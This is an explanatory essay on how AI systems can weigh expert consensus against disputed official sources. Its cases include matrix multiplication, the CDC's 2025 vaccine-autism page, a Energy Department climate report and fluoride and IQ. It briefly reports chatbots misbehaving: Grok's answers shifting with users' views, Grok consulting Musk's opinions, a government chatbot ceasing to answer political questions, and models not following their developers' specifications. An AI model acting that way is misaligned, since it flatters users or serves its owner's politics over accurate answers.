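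The second case is multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n means eight times the work. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.371. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries to write down. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

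In October 2026 OpenAI released a method for multiplying n-by-n matrices with an exponent of 2.25, meaning that the work grows roughly as n^2.25, and several researchers re-proved the result in other ways. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.76 at best, instead of the 4 that many had hoped for. A model whose training ended in September would give the exponent as between 2 and 2.371, and probably 2, which was a fair summary at the time.

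### A poll on an open conjecture is a forecast

Most computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they were predicting how an unanswered question would turn out, whereas most biologists who accept evolution are reporting what they think the evidence has shown. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why he believed this hypothesis and two similar conjectures, all three of which have now been disproved. His reasons were the many failed attempts to find faster algorithms and his own opinion.

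Experts could also be very sure on little evidence. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who expressed "extreme confidence" that the matrix exponent was 2, although he saw no strong argument for it. They disagreed about odds too. In a post from Computational Complexity (2018), Fortnow reports that Ryan Williams put the chance that P equals NP at 20 per cent, which Fortnow considers nearly 20 points too high.

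Such forecasts still have some value. In the same few months, AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis and the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, both of which most experts had expected to be true. Refutations may also be overrepresented so far, because refuting a claim that no fast algorithm exists requires finding only one, while proving it requires ruling out every possible algorithm, which is usually harder. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, warns that scientists can be too sceptical if they ignore all evidence short of a proof.

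The size of a refutation matters too. One of Gasarch's conjectures was that, when searching a list of n numbers for three that add up to zero, no algorithm could improve on n² steps by any fixed power. Anthropic's algorithm takes n^1.9992 steps, so the conjecture is false, but Gasarch still doubts that anyone can do much better than n².

When asked about a conjecture, an assistant should first search for a proof, since these answers can now change within a day. If it finds none, it should say something like "most experts expect this to be true, but nobody has proved it", and give the date. If there is a proof, it shouldn't wait for a new poll, which would mainly measure how many people had heard the news.

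### How far one study should move a settled claim

Empirical claims seldom end this way, because any one study could be wrong. Bayes's rule gives the size of the change. Suppose an assistant is 99 per cent sure of a claim, which is odds of 99 to 1. A new study contradicts it, and such a study is ten times likelier to appear if the claim is false than if it is true. The new odds are

99/1 × 1/10 = 99/10

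which is a probability of 99/109, or about 91 per cent. The study is worth taking seriously, but the claim is still very probably true. A second independent study of the same strength would bring the probability down to about 50 per cent, and a third to 9 per cent.

If a study finds a contrary result 80 per cent of the time when the claim is false and 5 per cent of the time when it is true, the factor is 16 rather than ten. That assumes a single test that the researchers planned in advance and would have published whatever it found. Surprising papers in the news have often gone through more selection, so the factor for them is often lower.

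| How the contrary result came about | Chance if the claim is false | Chance if it is true | Factor | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 80% | 5% | 16 | 86% |
| The most striking of five analyses | nearly 100% | 23% | 4.4 | 96% |
| At least one of 20 teams found it, and only that was reported | nearly 100% | 64% | 1.6 | 98% |

The last two rows assume that the analyses or teams are independent. They also leave out fraud, coding errors and faulty instruments, which would lower the factor further. An assistant usually can't tell how many analyses or teams there were, so it should look for a plan registered in advance and for replications. A large registered trial that contradicts a consensus built on small, weak studies might warrant a factor well above ten. In that case, the original 99 per cent was probably too high.

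The same rule explains why a proof is different. Suppose only one in a million proofs checked in Lean fails to establish its stated result. Even someone who had been 99 per cent sure that a result was false should, after seeing such a proof of it, put the chance that it is false at about 1 in 10,000.

### Living reviews and a live IPCC report

Some reviewers try to shorten the delay with a living systematic review, in which they keep searching, often every month, and add new studies as they appear. This is most useful where trials come out quickly and doctors need an answer, as with COVID-19 treatments. For most topics it would be a lot of work for little gain, since only 4 per cent of the reviews that Shojania and colleagues followed showed signs of needing an update within a year of the search.

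Frequent updates can also mislead. Trials with good results tend to come out sooner than those with disappointing ones, so an early version may look too favourable. Repeated testing also makes false positives more likely. If a treatment is useless and reviewers test it at the usual 5 per cent threshold after each of five equal batches of data, they have about a 14 per cent chance of finding an effect at least once. They can prevent this by using stricter thresholds.

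Chowdhary, in *AI for IPCC*, proposes something similar for climate reports. Software would start from the key papers on each topic and follow their citations in both directions. A language model would extract the findings and link each one to its source passage, and a different model would check them. The software would then insert the confirmed findings into an online version of the IPCC's reports, and people would check the additions. Chowdhary wants the search to find at least 90 per cent of the papers that past IPCC reports cited, which would be a good test of coverage.

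Finding papers is easier than assessing them. Al Khourdajie warned in 2025 that such tools couldn't properly judge a study's quality or weigh conflicting results. Chowdhary also suggests that the system could count the papers that support or oppose a new hypothesis, but this would bring back the problems of vote counting. Two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

A more basic difficulty is that IPCC ratings are negotiated, not calculated by a formula. A living review can add a trial to its calculation and publish a new estimate by the same method. But an AI that added a paper to an IPCC chapter and raised "medium confidence" to "high" would be presenting its own judgment as the IPCC's. Buck and colleagues think rival AI-written versions of the reports could appear, and people could choose the one they like best.

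An assistant can avoid this by reporting the old assessment separately from newer research. If someone asks whether Cape Town will become drier, it could say, "In 2021 the IPCC projected this with medium confidence, based on papers accepted by January of that year." It could then describe any later studies and say whether they change its own view.

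## What should an AI do when the authority of a source is itself disputed?

On 19 November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, rewrote its page *Autism and Vaccines*. An assistant that found both versions would have been wrong to follow its normal preference for the newer one.

The CDC used to tell parents that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. It now calls that conclusion "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that researchers have never ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines contribute to autism. The CDC has kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and explained in a footnote that the heading remains because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee, Bill Cassidy. Cassidy, a doctor who supports vaccines, responded that childhood vaccines "will not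 cause autism", according to KFF Health News.

The CDC cited no new research. Debra Houry, who had resigned as a top CDC official that August, asked several CDC scientists about the change, and none had known of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). CDC officials said political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the agency, were responsible (CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, later said he had ordered the change.

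### The evidence on the CDC's page

The page makes one fair point, which is that reviewers have been much surer about the MMR vaccine (measles, mumps and rubella) than about those babies get in their first months, such as DTaP (diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough).

| Review | MMR and autism | DTaP and autism |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine, 2012 | Evidence favours rejecting a link | Too little evidence to accept or reject a link |
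| US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, 2021 | No association, with high strength of evidence | Too little evidence to accept or reject a link |

In 2012, the Institute of Medicine examined 158 combinations of a vaccine and a health problem and found too little evidence to reach a conclusion on 135 of them. That finding is not a warning sign here, because it was mostly due to a lack of good studies.

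The CDC's new standard is also impossible to meet, because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. In 2019 Danish researchers reported on 657,461 children, about 1 per cent of whom were diagnosed with autism. Children who had the MMR vaccine were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. Even the top of that interval would mean only about two extra cases per 10,000 children. A larger study could only narrow the interval. The CDC's page discusses a Danish study from 2002 but not this one.

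The agency also applies its standard unevenly. It discounts the MMR studies partly because observational research "cannot prove causation", yet it sees reason for concern in the fact that autism diagnoses and the number of vaccines have both risen since the 1980s, which is much weaker observational evidence.

The CDC also cites a Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, which looked at 50 conditions and found no increased risk overall. The agency picks out one result from the supplementary tables, a 67 per cent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. Testing 50 conditions, and then splitting the children by year of birth, involves so many comparisons that at least one such result would probably appear by chance, as with the tumours in mice given glyphosate.

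### Doctors' answers, and chatbots'

The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics accused the CDC of promoting false information, as Patient Care Online (2025) reports. She cited more than 40 studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 studies and also found no causal link.

Some critics slightly overstated the agreement among researchers. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) claims that all researchers who studied the question reached the same conclusion, but a few reported a link. One study, which the CDC cites, found that parents of boys vaccinated against hepatitis B in the first month of life were three times as likely to report autism, although federal reviewers judged that evidence insufficient. AUCD's *Leading Autism and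 Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) acknowledges that such studies exist, so an assistant would do better to quote that statement.

The dispute has since spread to policy. A federal judge suspended the appointments of thirteen members of the committee that recommends vaccines, according to KFF. On 10 August 2026, President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. But *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research project had produced no evidence of a link. In October, HHS (2026) announced further measures to investigate vaccine injuries.

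Chatbots have mostly kept to the older answer. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test that October. ChatGPT cited the CDC's advice to give two doses of the measles vaccine, but said that the best available evidence shows the vaccine doesn't cause autism. In effect, it followed the CDC on doses and the wider research on autism, and it was right to do so.

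A chatbot's answers about vaccines can depend more on the user's opinions than on the CDC's. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored chatbots' answers from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (vaccines are safe and effective). When the user revealed nothing about their views, GPT averaged 9.8, Claude 8.4 and Grok 7.0. Grok's answers shifted a lot with the user's stated attitude to vaccines, while Claude's didn't shift at all. Using a GPT model as the scorer may have raised GPT's scores, but that can't easily explain why Grok shifted and Claude didn't.

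The US government launched the chatbot America.gov in September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions and got both correct and incorrect answers. According to AFP's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the chatbot initially contradicted some of Trump's political claims, but a day later it stopped answering some political questions.

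### The Energy Department's climate report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who used to run an oilfield services company, had chosen the five authors: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five were known for criticising mainstream climate science or policy.

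They accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet, so an assistant can't answer them by quoting the 97 per cent figure. Their main claims are:

- Many climate models exaggerate future warming.
- Most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend.
- Warming may do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good.
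- American policies would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate.

Some of this has support in mainstream research. The IPCC also has low confidence in long-term trends in hurricane frequency, and it gave less weight to models that warm too quickly. But in September 2025, more than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply of over 400 pages arguing that the report relied on selective evidence and misrepresented other people's work. For example, the five authors used a graph from a study led by Zeke Hausfather to suggest that older models had overestimated carbon dioxide, but the study mainly found that the models had predicted temperatures well. Of 17 projections, 14 matched the observed warming once the researchers allowed for differences between the expected and actual drivers of climate change.

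The National Academies published their own report on 17 September and paid for it themselves. Their committee reviewed the evidence behind the endangerment finding, the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. This finding was the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. The committee concluded that the finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time" and now had even stronger evidence behind it. It did not go through the Energy Department's claims one by one.

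The EPA repealed the finding anyway on 12 February 2026, and health and environmental groups sued within days. The agency had cited the Energy Department's report when it proposed the repeal, but it based the final rule on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorise such limits. An assistant therefore shouldn't present the repeal as a scientific finding that greenhouse gases are harmless.

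Trump had already ordered the United States on 7 January to withdraw from the IPCC and the UN's climate treaty. American scientists can still help write IPCC reports, but their government no longer takes part in approving the summaries. The withdrawal does not affect the science in the IPCC's existing reports.

### Two rules that fail

An assistant with the rule "follow the official body" would have reversed its answer on autism overnight, although nobody had learned anything new about autism. It would also have to choose when official bodies disagree. In September 2025, the Energy Department and the National Academies, which advise the government, gave very different impressions of how dangerous climate change is.

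Ignoring official bodies would be no better, because much of the best evidence against the CDC's new position comes from them. The Danish MMR study came mainly from researchers at a government institute, who used national health registers that no private group could have compiled. The CDC still publishes useful data, although *Gutting CDC* (Pitney, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that its staff had shrunk by 30 per cent by May 2026. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many American paediatricians no longer send families to the CDC for vaccine advice, and that some now write their own. But these paediatricians still need somebody to run large studies and count cases.

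An AI would do better to trust an agency for particular claims and to ask how it arrived at each one. The CDC's page has the same web address as before, but the agency's specialists apparently had no part in the new text. Software that ranks sources by their web address would miss that.

### Tests that a non-expert can apply

Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) proposes criteria for a layperson who has to choose between experts without being able to follow their technical arguments. Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) proposes similar criteria, with global warming as the example. She thinks anyone with a secondary education and access to the web can apply them.

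Credentials are easy to check but do little to settle such a dispute. Anderson ranks active researchers in the relevant field above scientists from other fields, and the field's leaders above both. The Energy Department's report partly meets this standard, because Christy, Curry and Spencer are climate scientists with long publication records, but Koonin is a physicist and McKitrick is an economist. The CDC's page lists no authors, and Kennedy is a lawyer.

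Both writers also look at interests. *Vaccines don't cause autism. Here's how we know* (Center for Science in the Public Interest, 2026) recounts that Andrew Wakefield, whose retracted 1998 paper started the MMR scare, had taken money from a law firm looking for a link between vaccines and autism. Before he took office, Kennedy had a financial stake in lawsuits over a different vaccine. But the American Academy of Pediatrics accepts donations from vaccine makers, and climate scientists need grants. An assistant should therefore look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone with an obvious stake, such as the 2019 MMR study, whose main funders were the Danish health ministry and a private foundation.

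Track records are more informative when an expert has made a prediction that outsiders can check. In Goldman's example, a layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. In April 2025 Kennedy promised that his department would know by September what had caused the rise in autism, but it missed that deadline. Christy and Spencer run a satellite temperature record that showed little or no warming in the 1990s, until other scientists found errors in it. The corrected record shows warming of roughly 0.15°C per decade since 1979.

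The next test is how experts respond to criticism. The two men accepted those corrections, which counts in their favour. Anderson is suspicious of people who avoid peer review or keep repeating a claim without answering its critics. The Energy Department invited comments on its report but dissolved the group in September 2025, before it published replies. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on how agencies must run advisory committees. In April 2026 the CDC's page still didn't mention the larger Danish MMR study.

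The CDC's critics also have to address its point about infant vaccines, and citing only MMR studies doesn't do that. The aluminium study partly addresses it, because several of those vaccines contain aluminium.

Agreement among independent bodies is the strongest of these tests, but bodies that have read the same studies aren't fully independent, so the number of separate populations studied matters more than the number of statements. Researchers in Yokohama found that autism diagnoses kept rising after Japan stopped using the MMR vaccine in 1993. Japan and Denmark have different vaccination schedules, health systems and politics, so it is hard to see how one bias could have produced both results.

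### The case against arguing from consensus

These tests tend to favour whoever already runs the institutions. If a field refused to hire or fund its dissenters, they would have weaker credentials, fewer papers and no professional bodies on their side. Some Alzheimer's researchers say this happened to them. They report that for decades grant panels and journals favoured the theory that a protein called amyloid causes the disease, and turned away work on other explanations.

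Scientists can also claim a consensus before they have one. In February 2020, 27 of them published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. The letter didn't disclose that one of its organisers, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded research at a virus laboratory in Wuhan. Nobody then had the evidence to rule out a laboratory accident, and the letter probably discouraged some scientists from discussing that possibility.

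Judith Curry makes a broader argument in *Climate change: no consensus on consensus*, a 2013 paper with Peter Webster. She argues that the IPCC's effort to reach agreement has biased climate research and should give way to open debate about the arguments. She resigned from her university post in 2017, partly because she no longer knew how to advise young scientists whose views might end their careers. Her argument is a good reason to look at the evidence behind an IPCC rating. But it counts at least as strongly against the Energy Department's report, which she co-wrote, because one politician chose its five authors and an open debate needs a wider range of people.

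The philosopher Kristen Intemann accepts mainstream climate science but doubts that the argument for climate policy should depend on consensus. In *Who Needs Consensus Anyway?* (2017), she argues that governments can have good reason to act without consensus, and that stressing it encourages opponents to attack it. People may also reject a policy because of their values, which no survey of scientists can change. This last point applies to the Energy Department's report, whose third claim is partly about which costs are worth paying.

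But people have long created doubt on purpose. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a few scientists helped to dispute the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. The companies only had to persuade people that scientists were still arguing and needed to do more research, rather than prove that cigarettes were safe.

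Frederick Seitz, one of the book's main figures, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences before he directed a research programme for a tobacco company. An assistant that judged him by credentials alone would have rated him highly, although he was a physicist, not an expert on smoking or the climate.

The CDC's argument that studies have not "ruled out" a link has the same form as the tobacco companies' argument, but that doesn't prove the CDC is insincere. Honest dissenters usually say what evidence would change their minds, and respond to that evidence when it appears. An assistant can check for this without accusing anyone of bad faith.

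### What the assistant can say

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares two replies to a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. The bad one calls the science "complex and still debated". The good one explains that scientists strongly reject the link and offers to explain why. Since the CDC's change, a good answer also has to mention the CDC, because the user may well find its page and wonder why the assistant left it out. For example:

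"The evidence is strongly against the claim that vaccines cause autism. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no increase in autism after the MMR vaccine, and in Japan diagnoses kept rising after the country stopped using it. The World Health Organization and the American Academy of Pediatrics say vaccines don't cause autism. The CDC said the same until November 2025 and now says the question is open, but it cited no new research for the change. There are fewer studies of some individual infant vaccines, but no good evidence that they cause autism."

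This answer names the dispute and reports who holds which view, but most of it is evidence that doesn't depend on the CDC. A user who distrusts every American agency can still check that evidence. On climate change, the assistant could point out that even the satellite record run by two of the Energy Department's five authors shows warming, and then turn to what the five dispute, which is how much harm the warming will do.

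In a conversation reproduced in *@GrokSet* (2026), a user asked Grok whether the CDC is a reliable source. Grok replied that the agency has a strong track record but "is not flawless", which is too vague to help anyone decide what to believe. An assistant could instead say that the CDC's page on autism is unreliable and explain why, and that its figures on measles cases are easier to trust because users can compare them with state health departments' figures.

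## How do these steps combine into one answer?

How an assistant handles a source such as the CDC's autism page depends partly on what its developer has told it to do. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models should behave. xAI has published Grok's system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to train Claude. In it, Askell and Carlsmith say Claude's confidence should follow the evidence, even when that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They say Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and they call deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice". They also want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people at once.

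These instructions would support an answer that contradicts the CDC on autism, but they would equally support a model's mistaken conclusion that the IPCC is wrong. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, so they don't rank sources or define what counts as a good reason to disagree with experts.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the assistant to use reliable sources for factual questions and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Each view should get attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance and evidence usually go together, but in the 1980s the bacterial theory of ulcers had growing evidence and little acceptance, and OpenAI doesn't explain which should count for more. The facts in an answer also shouldn't change with the user's phrasing. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified in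 August 2026 how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "Why does fluoride make children less intelligent?"

OpenAI ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. When to hedge also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, which the ranking doesn't specify. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the assistant has a probability p of being right. A confident answer scores 4p on average and a hedged one 3p + (1 − p), so the confident answer scores higher when p is above 50 per cent. If a confident wrong answer could hurt someone and scores −10 instead, p has to be above about 92 per cent.

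By default, OpenAI doesn't want the assistant to put percentages on its own uncertainty, but the assistant can still quote the IPCC's percentages, which express the panel's uncertainty.

xAI published Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that they told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes a July change that told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. For contentious topics, Grok 4 had to find sources "representing all parties and stakeholders", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

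Grok had also been looking up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. In response, xAI instructed it to base its answers on its own "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI (quoted in Willison, 2025). All these changes came within about three months, so Grok's instructions may have changed again since.

Of these documents, xAI's prompts went furthest in telling a model which sources to look for, but their rule suits science poorly. The tobacco industry was a stakeholder in the debate about smoking, so Grok would produce false balance if it gave each party equal space.

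In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful, to give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order doesn't define reliable information. Agencies must also charge the developer for removing a model if they end the contract because the model broke these rules. A developer selling to the health department might therefore hesitate to let its model contradict the CDC, even though the order requires the model to be truthful.

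None of these texts explains how to find out what experts think, or what to do when two reliable sources disagree. Users often can't see all the instructions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't publish the system prompts of their leading models. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their own developers' public documents and found that the models didn't always follow the rules in them.

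### Fluoride and children's IQ

Many American towns add fluoride to tap water to prevent tooth decay. A parent who asks whether the fluoride lowers children's IQ needs an answer about a particular dose. Federal health officials recommend 0.7 milligrams per litre. The World Health Organization's guideline limit is 1.5, and groundwater in parts of China and India naturally contains much more.

There is no well-known survey of researchers on this question, so the best place to start is a report that the US National Toxicology Program published in August 2024. Its reviewers concluded with moderate confidence that higher fluoride exposure, such as from water with more than 1.5 mg/L, is associated with lower IQ in children. The association appeared in 18 of the 19 studies they rated high quality. They had too little evidence to judge whether 0.7 mg/L has any effect.

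The rating applies to an association. Two earlier drafts went further and called fluoride a "presumed" hazard to children's development, but the reviewers dropped that label after a National Academies committee found they had not adequately supported it. The report's evidence is also older than its publication date suggests, because the main search for studies ended in May 2020.

In a January 2025 meta-analysis in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Kyla Taylor and colleagues pooled 59 studies that compared children with higher and lower fluoride exposure. The more exposed children had IQs 0.45 standard deviations lower, or about 7 points, since IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15. But 47 of the 59 studies had a high risk of bias. In studies that measured fluoride in each child's or mother's urine, IQ was 1.63 points lower for every extra milligram per litre, or 1.14 points lower in the better studies.

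A loss of one IQ point would make no noticeable difference to one child, but it could matter across a country. If average IQ fell from 100 to 98.86, the number of children scoring below 70 would rise from about 23 to 27 in 1,000. That calculation assumes fluoride causes the whole difference. These studies can't show that, because places with a lot of fluoride in the groundwater may also have more arsenic or poverty.

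An AI shouldn't multiply 1.63 by 0.7 and tell the parent that tap water lowers a child's IQ by 1.1 points, because the 1.63 is per milligram of fluoride per litre of urine, and urine also contains fluoride from toothpaste, tea and food. When Taylor and colleagues looked only at water with less than 1.5 mg/L of fluoride, they found no association with IQ across all the studies, but they did find one in the better studies. They described the data at these levels as limited and uncertain.

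The two reviews shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Taylor and several co-authors work at the institute that houses the National Toxicology Program, the meta-analysis began as part of the same project, and the reviews share most of their studies.

### The evidence at 0.7 milligrams

Studies of fluoridated towns conflict. In 2019 Canadian researchers reported on 512 mothers and their children. For each extra milligram of fluoride per litre in the mother's urine during pregnancy, boys' IQ was about 4.5 points lower, but girls' was not. Researchers who followed about a thousand people in Dunedin, New Zealand, found no difference in IQ between those who grew up with fluoridated water and those who didn't.

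A 2023 meta-analysis pooled eight comparisons between fluoridated areas and areas with less fluoride. Converted to IQ points, the pooled result was about 1 point higher in the fluoridated areas, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 points lower to 2.6 points higher. The lead author was California's state dental director and had a professional interest in fluoridation, so a newer study by people outside dentistry is useful.

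That study, published in *Science Advances* in November 2025 by the sociologist Rob Warren and his colleagues, used data on nearly 27,000 Americans who were at high school in 1980. Students who had grown up with the recommended level of fluoride did slightly better on tests of maths, reading and vocabulary, and the researchers found no clear sign of harm around age 60. These weren't IQ tests, and the researchers inferred exposure from where people went to school. Towns that added fluoride may also have had better schools. Still, the study adds new evidence, because neither of the two reviews could have included it.

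A large effect at 0.7 mg/L looks unlikely. These studies could have missed a small one, especially if it affected only some children, such as babies fed formula made with tap water.

Official decisions don't settle whether fluoridation affects IQ. In September 2024 a federal judge ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 mg/L posed an unreasonable risk under the law on toxic substances, but said he hadn't found with certainty that it was harmful. The Environmental Protection Agency appealed, and in April 2025 it announced that it would review the new evidence. An assistant should check whether that review is finished. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, but those bans aren't scientific findings about IQ, just as the repeal of the endangerment finding wasn't a scientific finding about greenhouse gases.

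### Three answers to the parent

An overstated answer could be:

"Yes. Government scientists have proved that fluoride in tap water lowers children's IQ by about seven points."

A falsely balanced one could be:

"Experts are divided. Some say fluoride damages children's brains, while others say it is completely safe. You'll have to decide for yourself."

An accurate one could be:

"It depends on the amount. In August 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that children who get a lot of fluoride, such as from water with more than 1.5 milligrams per litre, tend to have lower IQs. Those studies can't prove that fluoride is the cause. The recommended level in the US is 0.7, and the program found too little evidence to tell whether that amount affects IQ. A study of nearly 27,000 Americans, published in November 2025, found no harm to school test scores at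 about that level. I think a large effect is unlikely, but a small one is hard to rule out. Your water supplier can tell you your level, and if you have a private well, the water is worth testing."

Each change from the overstated answer corrects a particular mistake:

| Overstated | Accurate | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Government scientists" | The program's name and the date | The user can find the report and see how old it is |
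| "have proved" | "concluded, with moderate confidence" | The reviewers' own rating was one level below their highest |
| "lowers" | "tend to have lower IQs" | The studies found an association |
| "fluoride in tap water" | "more than 1.5 milligrams per litre" | Most American tap water has about half that |
| "by about seven points" | No figure | It comes mostly from studies at high risk of bias, many of them in places with far more fluoride |

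The answer "No, decades of research have proved that fluoride is safe" would overstate the case the other way. It leaves out the finding about higher levels, which matters to the nearly two million Americans whose public water supply has at least 1.5 mg/L.

The falsely balanced answer doesn't mention the dose, so a parent in Chicago and a parent whose well has 4 mg/L would get the same advice. It also leaves out the best-supported position, that high levels are a concern but there is no clear sign of harm at 0.7 mg/L. An assistant told to represent all parties could easily write such an answer.

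In the accurate answer, "I think" marks the one sentence that is the assistant's own judgment.

### A shorter procedure for quick questions

The full procedure is too slow for most conversations. To do all of this for fluoride, an assistant would have to read two long reviews, compare their lists of studies and look up half a dozen other papers and decisions. The user would have to wait, and the developer would have to pay for every page the model read. Four steps keep most of the value:

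1. Narrow the claim to a dose, a group of people and an outcome.
2. Find one recent assessment or systematic review of that claim, and look up its rating.
3. Search once for anything newer, including a retraction.
4. Give the answer with the source, its date and its rating.

The first step does the most for fluoride, since both bad answers go wrong by treating all doses alike. The short form leaves out the overlap between reviews, the re-analysis of individual studies and the history of the report. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that an assistant should express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, which is a good way to decide what else to cut. The parent could then get this:

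"It isn't clear that fluoride lowers children's IQ at the level recommended for American tap water (0.7 milligrams per litre), though a small effect is hard to rule out. Above 1.5 milligrams per litre, a 2024 US government review linked fluoride to lower IQ in children, with moderate confidence."

The assistant can skip even these steps for a question such as whether the Earth is flat. It should go back to the full procedure if the search in step 3 turns up a conflicting source, if an official body has recently changed its position without citing new research, or if the user names a study that seems to contradict the answer. It should also go back when a mistake could cause serious harm, for instance if a pregnant woman whose well water has 2 mg/L asks whether to stop drinking it.

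Developers could also have a model run the full procedure in advance for the few thousand scientific questions that people ask most, and save each answer with its date and sources. Most users would then get a careful answer quickly. But a saved answer about fluoride from October 2025 would not include the *Science Advances* study published a month later, so the assistant would still need to search for newer evidence before using a saved answer.
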